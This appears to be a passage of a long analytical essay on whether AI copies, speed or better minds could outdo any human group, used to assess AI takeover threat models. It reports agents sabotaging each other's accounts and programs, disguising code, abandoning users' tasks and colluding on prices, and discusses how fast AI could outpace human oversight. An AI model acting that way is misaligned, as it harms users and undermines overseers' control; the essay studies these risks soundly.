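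These two views are compatible. A small, well-organised team played better than its members could have played alone, and thousands of voters mostly followed it. This is evidence, though from only one game, that people can pool strategic judgement, but not that 58,000 people can pool it much better than twenty can, or that any number of them would play far above the level of the best individual.

Krush's influence also had a drawback that Condorcet's theorem would predict. Once most voters relied on her analysis, their mistakes were no longer independent, and the vote could not correct her mistake on move 54.

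The World was also handicapped because much of its discussion was public, and Kasparov read it during the game. The voting was insecure too. When someone claimed to have rigged the vote on move 51, Microsoft said this was impossible. Martin Sims, a team member, then tested Microsoft's claim and supplied about 5% of the vote on move 53 by himself. People planning to resist an AI would have similar problems if it could read their messages or pose as some of them.

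### The objection from companies

If an entity more capable than any person is so dangerous, companies should already have caused a catastrophe. They routinely design airliners, which no single engineer can do, and they pursue profit, which often conflicts with everyone else's interests.

Grace turns this into an objection by taking the usual argument for AI catastrophe and replacing the AI with a corporation. The result goes roughly like this:

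1. Companies are likely to pursue goals, because doing so is economically useful.
2. Those goals are likely to be disastrous if a company pursues them far enough. Maximising revenue may work well for a while, until the company has enough influence to do it in ways that blatantly harm society. And nobody knows how to give a company exactly the right goals.
3. Companies with bad goals are likely to take control of the future, because they are far more intelligent than individual humans and so gain power and resources more easily.

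Few people accept that conclusion. Companies cause real harm, but governments and other groups have more or less kept it under control. If the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion about companies, it can't by itself establish the conclusion about AI.

Grace expects defenders of the argument about AI to reply that companies are different because they are made of humans, who can rein them in, or because they are not smart or coherent enough. She doesn't deny this, but says the argument then has to mention these differences and show that AI would not have the same limitations. She considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but does not see how anyone could find it overwhelmingly likely.

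The objection works well against the argument Grace is criticising, in which "superhuman" means somewhat more capable than the most capable human. Companies already meet that standard for many kinds of work. But they can't meet the standard in the strong claim, which is to achieve what no group of humans could, because a company is a group of humans. Grace's objection therefore doesn't refute the strong claim, but it does mean that someone who predicts catastrophe needs that claim, or some other reason why an AI would be harder to stop than a company.

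Yudkowsky offers several such reasons in *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital. He agrees that companies are superhuman at work that can easily be divided among people. Boeing's best airliner, for example, is surely far better than anything one Boeing engineer could design. When work can't easily be divided, he thinks a company is about as good as its best people. If a company the size of Microsoft had tried to win at Go in 2010, it probably couldn't have played much better than its strongest player, so it would have lost to the world champion.

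He thinks business strategy is more like Go than like designing airliners. Prediction markets, in which people bet on what will happen, can combine many people's knowledge of near-term events, but nobody has found a comparable way to combine their strategic judgement. Companies therefore often end up "strategically dumber than their smartest employee". For example, according to a comment on the AI Impacts page, a company's share price often jumps at once when it fires a bad chief executive or abandons another mistake, because many outsiders had known about the mistake for years.

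Companies are also no faster than the people in them. They can hire better staff, but they can't redesign their employees' brains. And every company has to deal with rivals, governments and trading partners whose people think as fast as its own. Yudkowsky argues that an AI could avoid all these limits by running faster, improving its own workings, and adding copies of itself that cooperate perfectly.

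Yudkowsky's point about speed is hard to dispute, given Amdahl's law. His point about strategy is less secure because it rests on examples rather than measurements. One example is Kasparov's victory over the World. The World lost, but it held a drawn position for more than fifty moves without a player as good as Kasparov. With an organiser like Krush, a group can combine strategic judgement to some extent. Yudkowsky is right, though, that the game is not an example of a group playing far above the best individual.

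How much Yudkowsky's distinction matters depends on what would decide a conflict between humanity and an AI. If the outcome depended on strategy, an AI might need to be only somewhat better than the best human strategists, because other people would add little to their plans. But defending a country also involves designing and manufacturing weapons, moving supplies and searching thousands of computer networks for intruders. Millions of people can divide much of this work among themselves, and an AI would have to outperform all of them at once.

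### Employees who can refuse

Even a company with a very harmful plan has to find people to carry it out. Yudkowsky remarks that tobacco companies still consist of humans who might object to being turned into paperclips, a reference to a thought experiment in which an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips converts everything, including people, into them. The law can also punish individuals. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, the employees who arranged it would risk prison, while the company would keep much of the benefit.

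Large plots are fragile for this reason. Suppose a plan needs 100 employees, and each has a 99% chance of going along with it and keeping quiet. If they decide independently, the chance that all 100 do so is about 37%. With 1,000 employees, it is about 1 in 23,000.

But people don't decide independently, any more than Condorcet's voters do. They look at what their colleagues are doing and worry about their jobs or safety. Governments have found enough people to carry out genocides, and tobacco companies have always found enough staff. So the possibility that people will refuse does little to protect outsiders, especially when the harm is legal, gradual or far away. It protects much better against human extinction, because the employees, directors and shareholders would die too.

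An AI made of many copies of one system might not have this safeguard. If the system had a harmful goal, its copies would probably share it, and they would not need to keep humans alive to protect themselves. The copies might still fail to cooperate, and they could then give each other away, as Kraus suggests imperfectly loyal AI agents could. But that is a less reliable safeguard than a board of directors' desire to stay alive.

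The good record of companies is therefore poor evidence about what a company would do if AI systems did most of its work. It is better evidence about an AI that still has to rely on human employees, provided those employees know what they are working on. In Yudkowsky's story about the protein factory, the person who mixes the ingredients doesn't know what they are for, so has no reason to refuse.

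## Speed, numbers and coordination

If an AI were only as capable as a good employee, its developer could still run it on faster chips, start thousands of copies, and give every copy the same training and goal. The AI could then outdo any human group even if no copy ever had an idea that a person couldn't have. In Bostrom's terms, it would be a speed or collective superintelligence but not a quality superintelligence.

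### Ten fast workers or ten thousand ordinary ones

In the earlier example of Amdahl's law, one year of a twenty-year job is serial work, so no number of ordinary workers can finish the job in less than a year. Faster workers get through the serial part sooner as well. If each works *k* times as fast as a person, the formula becomes

S = k/((1 − p) + p/N)

As the number of workers grows, *S* approaches *k*/(1 − *p*). This limit is 20 for ordinary workers and 200 for workers ten times as fast.

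| Team | Time to finish the job |
|---|---|
| 1 ordinary worker | 20 years |
| 10,000 ordinary workers | 1 year |
| 10 workers, ten times as fast | 3.5 months |
| 10,000 workers, ten times as fast | 5 weeks |

Ten fast workers supply only as much labour as a hundred ordinary ones, but they finish in less than a third of the time ten thousand ordinary workers need. They also have less organising to do, because ten workers form only 45 pairs who might need to talk to each other, while ten thousand form about 50 million. A government can recruit more people to match a larger opponent, but recruitment doesn't help against one that is faster at serial work.

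Customers can already pay for some extra speed. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the AI company's announcement of its latest models, an optional fast mode generates text up to 2.5 times faster for twice the price. That is far below the factor of thousands that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine, although the models already write far faster than people do. Even so, a model may not finish a task sooner than an expert, because it may write pages of reasoning to settle something the expert sees at a glance.

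### Several hundred million copies

Numbers alone might still suffice if they were large enough. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky (2022) calculated how many copies of a human-level AI its developer could run. He assumed that training such a system costs far more than running it, much as Windows was expensive to develop but is cheap to run at home.

Suppose that around 2036 someone trains an AI that can do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. Training it takes 10^30 arithmetic operations, and running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The computing power used for training could run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, or it could run 300 million copies for a year each. If the training took four months, the same machines could run over 900 million copies at once.

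Three hundred million copies would be more than a thousand times the staff of Google or Intel, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky calls this a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and research how to run more copies on the hardware they had. There might soon be billions. He suggests imagining a huge and growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet, which would be alarming even if none of them were superintelligent.

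The figures come from a report by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates AI's computing needs partly by comparison with the human brain. Karnofsky assumes that running each copy takes about a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate, and that the training run is about ten times as large as her central estimate of what will be possible in 2036. Using both of her central figures would give about 3 million copies, a hundredth of his figure. Karnofsky replies that Cotra's central assumptions, taken as a whole, imply that human-level AI will arrive later and take a much larger training run, which would increase the number of copies. The number therefore depends heavily on when human-level AI arrives. If it arrives early, after a relatively small training run, there will be fewer copies at first.

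### The same estimate with 2026 figures

The largest known training run listed by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, is Grok 4's. It used about 5 × 10^26 operations, a two-thousandth of what Karnofsky assumed. If each copy needs as much computation to run as he assumed, that is enough to run about 160,000 copies for a year, roughly the staff of one big technology company. The computation used in training runs has been growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, a run would reach 10^30 operations around 2030, several years before Karnofsky's date.

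But AI companies now own far more chips than a single training run uses, so Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, count chips. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is in short supply, so they use projected shipments of this memory from 2025 to 2027 to estimate how many chips manufacturers can make and how many agents those chips could run. (An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor.) They conclude that two years of production could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents that use today's most capable models, or billions that use cheaper ones. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, puts the upper bound at nearly 2 billion.

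An agent can also work 8,760 hours a year, while a full-time employee works about 2,000, so a hundred million agents could put in as many hours as about 440 million people. These estimates are likely to go out of date quickly. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

So Karnofsky's several hundred million copies now look realistic within a few years, though for a different reason. His copies all ran on one developer's computers. Li and Bye's agents would use most of the world's new AI chips, and would be copies of several companies' models working for millions of different customers. A company with a tenth of the chips might run ten million agents, but only by turning its customers away. The chips are unlikely to be idle, since *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla,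 2026) finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than supply. Today's agents can't do everything that a remote worker can, so an hour of their work is not always worth an hour of a person's.

### A country of geniuses

In 2024, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the best-known description of where this might lead: a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He meant millions of copies of one model, each more capable than a Nobel laureate in most fields and working ten to a hundred times faster than a person. This combines all three of Bostrom's kinds of superintelligence. Without the genius and the speed, it would be comparable to large countries that already exist.

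Even so, a country of copies would have one advantage over an ordinary country. Each new surgeon needs more than a decade of training, whereas a developer has to train an AI only once for every copy to have all its skills.

However, what a copy learns on the job stays with that copy unless it tells the others, and it may not tell them well. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which groups of four agents had to make a decision, such as whom to hire. The facts that all four agents knew pointed to the wrong candidate, while facts that only one agent knew pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5, one of the company's strongest models, chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17 to 36% for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Human committees have the same weakness, since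 they tend to discuss what everyone already knows. In this test at least, being copies of the same model did not remove that weakness, although a more capable model did much better.

### What teams of agents have done

The most impressive results so far come from mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in 1995, says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. In August 2026 dozens of Claude agents at Anthropic wrote out a proof of it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. They wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in 11 days. Mathematicians had been preparing their own Lean proof since 2024 and expected it to take years.

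One researcher, Tianyi Peng, occasionally told the agents what to work on next ("push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon"). According to Anthropic, people's mathematical input was limited to high-level instructions of this kind. But the agents relied heavily on earlier human work, since they followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument and built on an existing library of mathematics in Lean.

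The agents also needed a platform called Prove2Me, which Peng and his collaborators had designed. In the first attempts, the agents soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. Prove2Me fixed this by keeping a map of which theorems depended on which others, so any agent could look up what still needed proving.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that a later team of 1,000 agents, using a newer model, proved the theorem again in 28.7 hours without the platform and with nobody steering them. One agent led and the other 999 helped, using an ordinary shared database to claim tasks and leave notes. Their proof was a seventh as long as the first one. The researchers gave them a head start by providing a list of 60 statements to prove, the definitions they needed and 47 lemmas (smaller results) that the first team had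 already proved. The second run was about nine times faster than the first, but the better model and the head start could explain much of that, so it is hard to say how much came from having more agents.

The company Axiom Math took on a larger theorem, the classification of finite simple groups, which are the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof that the list of these groups is complete runs to about 15,000 pages by about a hundred mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of agents formalized the classification in 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The agents also exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published arguments. People did more here than in the Fermat project. Axiom's engineers and mathematicians directed the agents and gave them a blueprint to start from, and *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups,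 formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, names 31 human contributors.

For comparison, fifteen people had earlier taken six years to put the Feit–Thompson theorem, an important part of the classification, into a computer-checked form like Lean's. That figure comes from Han (韩, 2026), whose article *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* describes a separate Chinese project on the same classification. Its AI system dealt with the Feit–Thompson theorem and three others in about seven months.

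These are good examples of AI doing what no human group could do in the time available, at least without AI of its own. A larger group might have finished sooner than the fifteen people who took six years, but it is hard to believe that any group could have checked the whole classification in 24 days. These examples do not, however, show AI finding what people could not. As TNW's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* points out, the Fermat project verified old mathematics, which is easier than discovering new mathematics.

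The work was also unusually well suited to a large group of agents. Lean rejects every faulty step, so one agent's mistake can't ruin another's work unnoticed, and every agent can tell when the job is finished. Programming sometimes has the same features. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Carlini, another Anthropic researcher, describes an experiment in which 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor, for $20,000 and without active human help. That project also had a clear test, which was whether the compiler could build the Linux operating system.

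### Copies that make the same mistakes

Identical copies of an AI would all make the same mistakes, and none of them would notice. Condorcet's theorem assumes that voters are independent, and 300 million copies that always agree are in effect a single voter. Even partial agreement removes most of the benefit of averaging estimates. If the errors have a correlation of *r*, the average of any number of estimates is no more accurate than the average of 1/*r* independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, a figure chosen for illustration, averaging the estimates of 300 million copies would be about as accurate as averaging those of ten independent forecasters.

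Copies do behave alike. When Anthropic started 30 agents on building a game at the same time, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. When another group was told to make something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program, and those that made the same choice ran into similar failures. Agents that had to share a limited system for running jobs flooded it with requests. In one run, the system accepted 117 of their 2.4 million requests.

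These agents had nearly identical instructions and histories. Agents with different ones should behave less alike, and an experiment on finding security flaws in software suggests that they do. A group of 45 cooperating agents, free to search anywhere, found 266 flaws. Independent agents, each assigned one part of the code, found 21 using about a quarter as much computing. The two lists had 12 flaws in common. Much of the difference came from where the agents looked, since about half of the group's discoveries were in places the independent agents had not been told to search. So a developer can get some variety by giving copies different jobs. Different jobs wouldn't remove a blind spot that comes from the copies' training, but a checker such as Lean, or a different company's model, might catch the resulting mistakes.

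Shared weaknesses would also help anyone fighting the AI, because a trick that fooled one copy would probably fool many others in the same position. Models may become harder to fool as they improve. Anthropic tested agents that had to choose routes using reports from four informants, one of whom sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of the company's mid-sized Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed at around 85%.

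### The cost of working together

In most large projects, unlike in the search for security flaws, one agent's failure can spoil the others' work. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, groups of 10 to 80 agents spent twelve hours on a text-based fantasy game. With the older models, larger groups got a smaller share of their changes into the finished program, because the changes kept conflicting and the agents abandoned them. Two newer models avoided conflicts mainly by having each agent keep to its own files. Only the newest model tested, Sonnet 5, both worked on shared files and got most of its changes accepted.

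All the games were bad. Their interfaces were baffling and they didn't run at a playable speed. Giving the agents set roles or making one chief executive made little difference. A thousand agents can prove a theorem when a computer checks each step, but here no agent seems to have been able to tell the others that the game wasn't fun. Anthropic attributes this to the models' poor taste in games, a limit on their quality that adding more agents doesn't fix.

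Other overheads look more like ordinary engineering problems. At Cursor, which makes programming tools, agents kept making conflicting edits to oversized files that they all needed to change. Cursor let agents flag such a file, blocked further changes to it and had another agent split it into smaller ones. When Martin and colleagues ran 100 agents on one shared machine, it ran out of memory, disk space or processing power so often that they had to stop or restart more than half of the runs. They solved this by giving each agent its own machine.

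Better organisation can also turn serial work into parallel work. Han reports that the longest chain of dependent results in the Chinese project on finite groups was 458 levels deep. If every proof had to wait for the ones below it, adding more agents could not have sped up work on that chain. But once the statement of a lemma is settled, one agent can prove it while another uses it. Prove2Me kept statements and proofs in separate files to make this easier.

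Even so, running independent tasks at the same time made the Chinese project only 4.2 times faster. By Amdahl's law, at most about 24% of a job with that speed-up has to be done in sequence, and less if the project had too few agents to reach its maximum speed-up. A company with 300 million copies would reach the maximum on nearly all its projects. It would then gain more from running many projects at once, or from making each copy faster, than from adding copies to a project.

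### Copies that want different things

Karnofsky's argument requires the copies to be on the same side. People often object that if many companies and governments have AI, their systems will keep one another in check. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power among AIs doesn't protect humans if the AIs have different goals from ours and are willing to coordinate against us. In that case, the outcome depends on how many AIs there are, and what resources they have, compared with humans.

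Agents are not necessarily willing to coordinate just because they are copies of the same model. Anthropic asked three copies of one model to translate the same program, each into a different programming language, without telling them about each other. They soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that kept killing the others' programs, and disguised their own code as someone else's. With two of the older models, most of these conflicts ended by force or never ended. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, sometimes after one copy had first locked the others out. In several cases the copies held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers gave up the task their users had set.

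Milder versions of the same problem show up in everyday work. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai et al., 2026), agents shared things like a computing budget or a group food order on behalf of several simulated users. In all four test settings, the users did worse as a group when each had a separate agent than when one agent served them all. Some teams stalled as they grew, and some agents overrode other users' requests. Appointing a leader and stating priorities clearly helped when the agents shared a budget.

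Agents can also find a common interest that nobody gave them. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents acted as competing sellers, each told to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They still matched one another's prices to the penny without any channel, by watching a public list, so customers could not have relied on them to compete.

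The experiments suggest that today's copies mostly follow their instructions, and cooperate when those instructions give them a reason to. Treating a hundred million agents that work for different customers as a single opponent is therefore a poor approximation. But researchers assigned all the goals in these experiments. If a harmful goal came from training itself, every copy would start with it, and agents working for rival companies might have more in common with one another than with their users. The truces are then worrying as well as encouraging, because the newest models are the best at settling their differences, and that skill would make it easier for them to unite against people if they ever had that goal.

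### Fast minds in a slow world

A mind that thinks a thousand times faster than ours would still have to wait for physical processes such as deliveries and cell growth. Suppose three months of the serial year in the twenty-year job are spent waiting for cells to grow. Workers ten times as fast can cut the other nine months to about four weeks. With enough of them, the job then takes about four months rather than the five weeks in the table, and no increase in speed could bring it below three months.

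Even agents that work entirely on computers seem to spend time waiting. The first Fermat team produced about six billion tokens, the short pieces of text that models write in, or roughly 6,300 a second. If there were sixty agents, each averaged about 105 a second. The thousand agents in the second run used a third as many tokens and averaged about 19 a second each. The comparison is rough because the second team used a different model, but many of its agents may have been waiting for Lean to check their work or for the lead to assign them more.

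This kind of waiting wastes less than it would in a human company, because an idle employee still draws a salary, while the chips that run an idle agent can run another one. An AI could also use the time to prepare for each way an experiment might turn out, so that it can start the next step as soon as the result arrives. But it would still lose days, and in a conflict those days give its opponents time to react.

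Human overseers would also be slow compared with the AI. In the run with a thousand agents, Martin and colleagues had an automatic classifier check every command before it took effect. A human reviewer who spent ten seconds on each command would have fallen behind almost at once. Defenders can therefore keep up with fast AI only by using fast AI themselves or by forcing it to wait for them. How much time they gain by making it wait depends on what the AI is trying to do. An attacker breaking into computer networks faces few unavoidable delays, but designing a new weapon requires building and testing it, and slow experiments would delay a fast AI almost as much as they delay people.

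## Whether a better mind could think what no group can

Some problems may need an idea that nobody in a group is able to have. Adding more people of the same kind or speeding them up would not help. Solving such a problem would take what Bostrom calls a quality superintelligence, a mind that thinks better than ours. People disagree more about this route to the strong claim than about speed or numbers, because we have never seen a mind as far beyond ours as ours is beyond those of other animals.

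### Chimpanzees and rockets

A million chimpanzees could not design a rocket in a million years, even if they thought a thousand times faster than they do. Human brains are only about three times as large as theirs. A fairly modest difference between brains thus seems to let us achieve some things that no number of chimpanzees could, and perhaps an AI could have the same advantage over us.

People who make this argument sometimes rank minds on a single scale. In *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, Vinding quotes one that puts rats at 30, chimpanzees at 60, a village idiot at 90, an average person at 98, and Einstein at 100. Future AI might score hundreds of points higher. If the scale is right, all humans fall within a narrow band, and the difference between Einstein and the rest of us hardly matters.

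The chimpanzee example shows that numbers can't always make up for quality of mind, but not that there is another step of the same kind above us. Vinding thinks there isn't, because the step from chimpanzees to us was from nothing to something. Chimpanzees have no symbolic language and no technology that each generation improves, while we have both. An AI could improve our physics, but it couldn't repeat the step from no physics to some.

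He also argues that this step happened mostly outside our brains. People with brains much like ours have existed for about 300,000 years, and for nearly all of that time no number of them could have designed a rocket either. They had no writing, mathematics or metalworking, which took thousands of years of cultural development.

The sociologist Harry Collins, in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, also gives culture a central role. He accepts that computers working with fixed rules or clean data can make discoveries people can't, through sheer speed and endurance. But scientists first have to agree on what counts as data, and he thinks they do this by inventing new language together. In the 1980s, for example, people credited a program called BACON with rediscovering Kepler's laws of planetary motion. It had found the pattern in data that already fitted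 the laws, so people had done the harder part.

These are good reasons to doubt that a better brain would achieve much on its own. But a culture is only useful to a mind that can absorb it. People have raised chimpanzees in human homes and taught some of them signs, but none has learned a full language. AI models do absorb our culture, because they learn from a large share of everything people have written, so humans would not be the only ones to benefit from it. Collins's objection applies to an AI that works apart from scientists, but many models already work alongside them.

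Vinding's expectation that the remaining steps will be smaller is also only a guess. The Oxford physicist David Deutsch, who otherwise has a high opinion of human abilities, gives a reason to doubt it in a conversation hosted by Walker, *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker*. Nobody asked in 1900 how the world would generate electricity in 2000 would have pointed to the uranium atom. Physicists could already predict the motions of the planets very well but had no idea what they were missing.

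### What evolution had no reason to perfect

The human brain roughly tripled in size over about three million years, which is fast for evolution. It had to fit through the birth canal and run on about 20 watts, and it evolved to help our ancestors survive rather than to do physics. They presumably started building civilisations about as soon as they were clever enough, so it would be a strange coincidence if they had also reached the limit of how clever anything can be.

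Arithmetic shows how bad our brains can be at a task. According to *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, the processor in a cheap smartphone can multiply more pairs of 1,000-digit numbers in one second than a person could in a lifetime. We are bad at multiplication because evolution never had a reason to make us good at it, not because it is inherently difficult. We are better suited to chess, which depends partly on recognising patterns. In 1997 IBM needed a machine with 480 custom chips to narrowly beat Kasparov, but a laptop program can now easily beat any human.

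The essay calls the idea that the best scientists are already close to a limit on how clever an insight can be a coherent hypothesis with no evidence. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from AI Futures, a group that expects very rapid AI progress, is blunter. It compares setting the limit at the best human performance to learning that the fastest runner reaches 25 miles per hour and concluding that this must be the speed of light.

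This argument makes it unlikely that human ability is the limit for most tasks, but it doesn't establish how high the limit is. For some tasks, perhaps including forecasting and persuasion, the limit could be only a little above what the best humans can do.

In chess, the best humans may be fairly close to the limit. Vinding puts a typical early beginner's rating at about 300 and the highest human rating ever, Magnus Carlsen's, at 2882. He cites estimates that a perfect player would be rated about 3600. The gap between the beginner and Carlsen is then more than three times the gap between Carlsen and perfection, the opposite of what the rat-to-Einstein scale would suggest. But even the smaller gap can be decisive in a contest. By the Elo formula, Carlsen could expect fewer than two points from a hundred games against the perfect player.

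### A whole problem in one head

People who work together have to put their thoughts into words, which is slow. In TNO's *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022), an interviewer cited a finding that people consciously process about 50 bits of information per second. Deutsch thought this was too low for thinking, since the brain does many things in parallel. The figure is more plausible for talking. Someone who talked at 50 bits per second for a working year of 2,000 hours would pass on about 45 megabytes, which a fast internet connection can carry in less than half a second.

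The slowness matters most when nobody knows which facts are worth mentioning. Suppose a discovery depends on connecting two facts out of a thousand. One mind that knows all thousand could notice any of the 499,500 possible pairs. If ten specialists know a hundred facts each, with no overlap, the same specialist knows both facts in only about 10% of the pairs. If the discovery depends on three facts, the share falls to about 1%. In the other cases, someone has to mention a fact to a colleague without knowing that it matters.

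Teams of AI agents have this problem too. In Anthropic's experiment with groups of four, even the best groups did worse than a single agent that had all the facts. The advantage therefore comes from holding a great deal of information in one mind, and a developer can't get it just by running more copies.

The example makes human specialists look worse than they are, because specialists don't compare facts at random. Deutsch made a similar point to TNO about chess players, who try to understand a position instead of going through all the options. A good theory summarises thousands of facts, and a chemist who knows the theory can ask a physicist for the one that is missing. But the chemist first has to suspect that a fact is missing.

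### The best of eight billion

If a problem needs one exceptional mind, humanity can look for the most able person alive. The table shows how much it would help to have more people to choose from if ability followed a normal distribution, the bell curve that men's heights roughly follow. For each group, it gives the level that one member could be expected to exceed, in standard deviations above the average.

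| Group | Level of the best member |
|---|---|
| A village of 100 | 2.3 |
| A city of 1 million | 4.8 |
| The world's 8 billion people | 6.3 |
| A thousand such worlds | 7.3 |

Finding someone one standard deviation better than the best person on Earth would take a population about a thousand times as large as Earth's. Finding someone two standard deviations better would take a population nearly three thousand times as large as that. If a developer could improve an AI by the same amount with a better training method, no human institution could keep up by recruiting.

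AI Futures, by contrast, argues that we have no reason to treat the current best as the limit, since the best person in a city is better than the best in a village, and the best in the world is better still. Both points can be true, because the best member of a group improves as the group grows, but very slowly.

However, the calculation assumes that the bell curve holds far from the average, which isn't true for height. With the average and spread used earlier for men's heights, the tallest of 8 billion men should be about 219 cm. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record, was 272 cm because of a pituitary disorder. AI Futures thinks talent also has more extreme outliers than a bell curve predicts. If so, the table underestimates what a large population can produce.

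The table also assumes that we can find the most able person and give them the education they need. Many of the people with the most talent for physics have probably never seen a physics textbook, so in this respect the table overestimates what humans can do.

More fundamentally, standard deviations measure how rare an ability is, not what someone can do with it. Someone at 7.3 might solve problems that no one at 6.3 ever could, or might solve the same problems a few months sooner, and the table doesn't show which. It also counts only the best member of each group, although people can sometimes combine their ideas, and it treats ability as a single number.

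### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch rejects the idea that a better mind could have thoughts permanently beyond us. He holds that humans are *universal explainers*, which means that we can understand anything that can be understood. He sets out the argument in an interview by Patel, *David Deutsch*. It goes roughly like this:

1. A universal computer can run any program, given enough time and memory. The brain is one.
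2. Our hardware therefore limits us only in speed and memory.
3. We can extend both. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.
4. So an AI can't reach any explanation that we couldn't also reach.

The astronomer Martin Rees thinks some concepts may be as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond apes, because we lack the right kind of brain. Deutsch replies that if a concept required a special brain part, that part would be a kind of computer, so an artificial device could do the same job and we could connect it to an ordinary brain.

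Patel objects that people differ enormously. More than a fifth of Americans are at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, and he says people at that level can't, for example, find the expiry date on a driving licence. He asks whether they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch says that, brain damage aside, they could, if they acquired the necessary knowledge and had a reason to want it. He compares them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn.

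Patel then says that the IQ scores of identical twins who grew up apart have a correlation of about 0.8. Deutsch answers that genes might affect IQ indirectly, for instance through some trait that changes how adults treat a child. The psychologist Steven Pinker, the other guest in the conversation with Walker, says that genetic differences matter for almost every measurable psychological trait. That makes it hard to believe that everyone has the same potential in practice, but it doesn't refute the claim of universality, since people who differ greatly in speed and memory could still eventually understand the same things.

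Deutsch's argument is weak as a reply to the strong claim because it covers only what people could eventually do. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) compares his position to saying that all computers are equally capable because each can in theory run any program. Deutsch grants that we couldn't solve some problems within the age of the universe. His example is the travelling salesman problem, which involves finding the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start.

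With 20 cities, there are about 6 × 10^16 possible routes. A person who checked one every second would need nearly two billion years. A better method, known since the 1960s, takes roughly 400 million steps, or about 13 years at one step per second. A computer that does a billion steps per second would finish in less than half a second. The person and the computer can both follow either method, so they are equals in Deutsch's sense, but only the computer could finish within a week. The better method alone cut the work by a factor of more than a hundred million, which suggests how much a mind better at finding such methods might gain.

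Deutsch's argument therefore counts against only one reading of the strong claim, that humans could *never* do what an AI does. It is compatible with an AI doing things no human group could do in time, which is all the argument for catastrophe requires. It also assumes that humans can use AI technology to speed up their own thinking. Nobody can yet speed up a brain by connecting it to a data centre, and an AI fighting us would have no reason to wait until we could.

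Some readers doubt even the claim about "never". In *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, one commenter points out that you can carry out every step of a calculation without understanding the result. Another says they could have taught their kindergarten self to manipulate the symbols of advanced mathematics, but the child would have had no idea why anyone would do it. Deutsch likes to quote Einstein's remark "My pencil and I are more clever than I". The second commenter answers that the understanding must then be in the man and the pencil together.

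Deutsch could reply that the child grew up and did understand. This is a fair answer for a child, who has years to learn and a brain that is still developing. But an adult faced with an idea too large for human memory would need brain extensions that don't exist. Until they do, a limit on how much we can hold in mind may also limit which ideas we can understand.

### Whether intelligence is one scale

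The rat-to-Einstein scale and the table both treat intelligence as one quantity. Pinker rejects this in the conversation with Walker. He thinks of intelligence as a mechanism that solves certain problems in certain environments, not as a substance that Einstein had more of than the man in the street. On this view, nobody can make a super-Einstein by purifying the substance and adding more. There is some evidence for his view among animals. Vinding notes that chimpanzees have better working memory than we do, though they are 38 points below the average human on the scale he quotes.

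The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar objection in the article AI Futures is responding to. They say intelligence is not well defined, "let alone measurable on a one-dimensional scale", especially when we compare species. They prefer to talk about power, meaning the ability to change one's environment.

AI Futures' favourite answer to this is a parody, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel et al., 2017), which pretends to prove that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Each of its seven arguments is modelled on a real argument against superintelligence. One is that size has no single measure. As AI Futures retells it, a snake forty feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person in one way and smaller in another, and a hot-air balloon might have a negative size if we go by weight. But a jumbo jet is obviously larger than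 a person, even though size has no single measure.

Another of the seven, the "universality of human largeness", is a parody of arguments like Deutsch's. A third is that people and machines together will always be larger than machines alone. A person standing on the roof of a train is, together with the train, larger than the train alone, but that wouldn't help them stop it. Gwern later had an AI write a 23,000-word sequel, *On the Impossibility of Superintelligent Rubik's Cube Solvers*, about why machines will never truly solve the puzzle as humans do.

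The parody works against the argument that superhuman intelligence makes no sense because intelligence has many dimensions. A jumbo jet is longer and heavier than a person and takes up more space, so it is bigger by any of these measures. Similarly, an AI that was better than people at every kind of thinking would be more intelligent on any reasonable definition.

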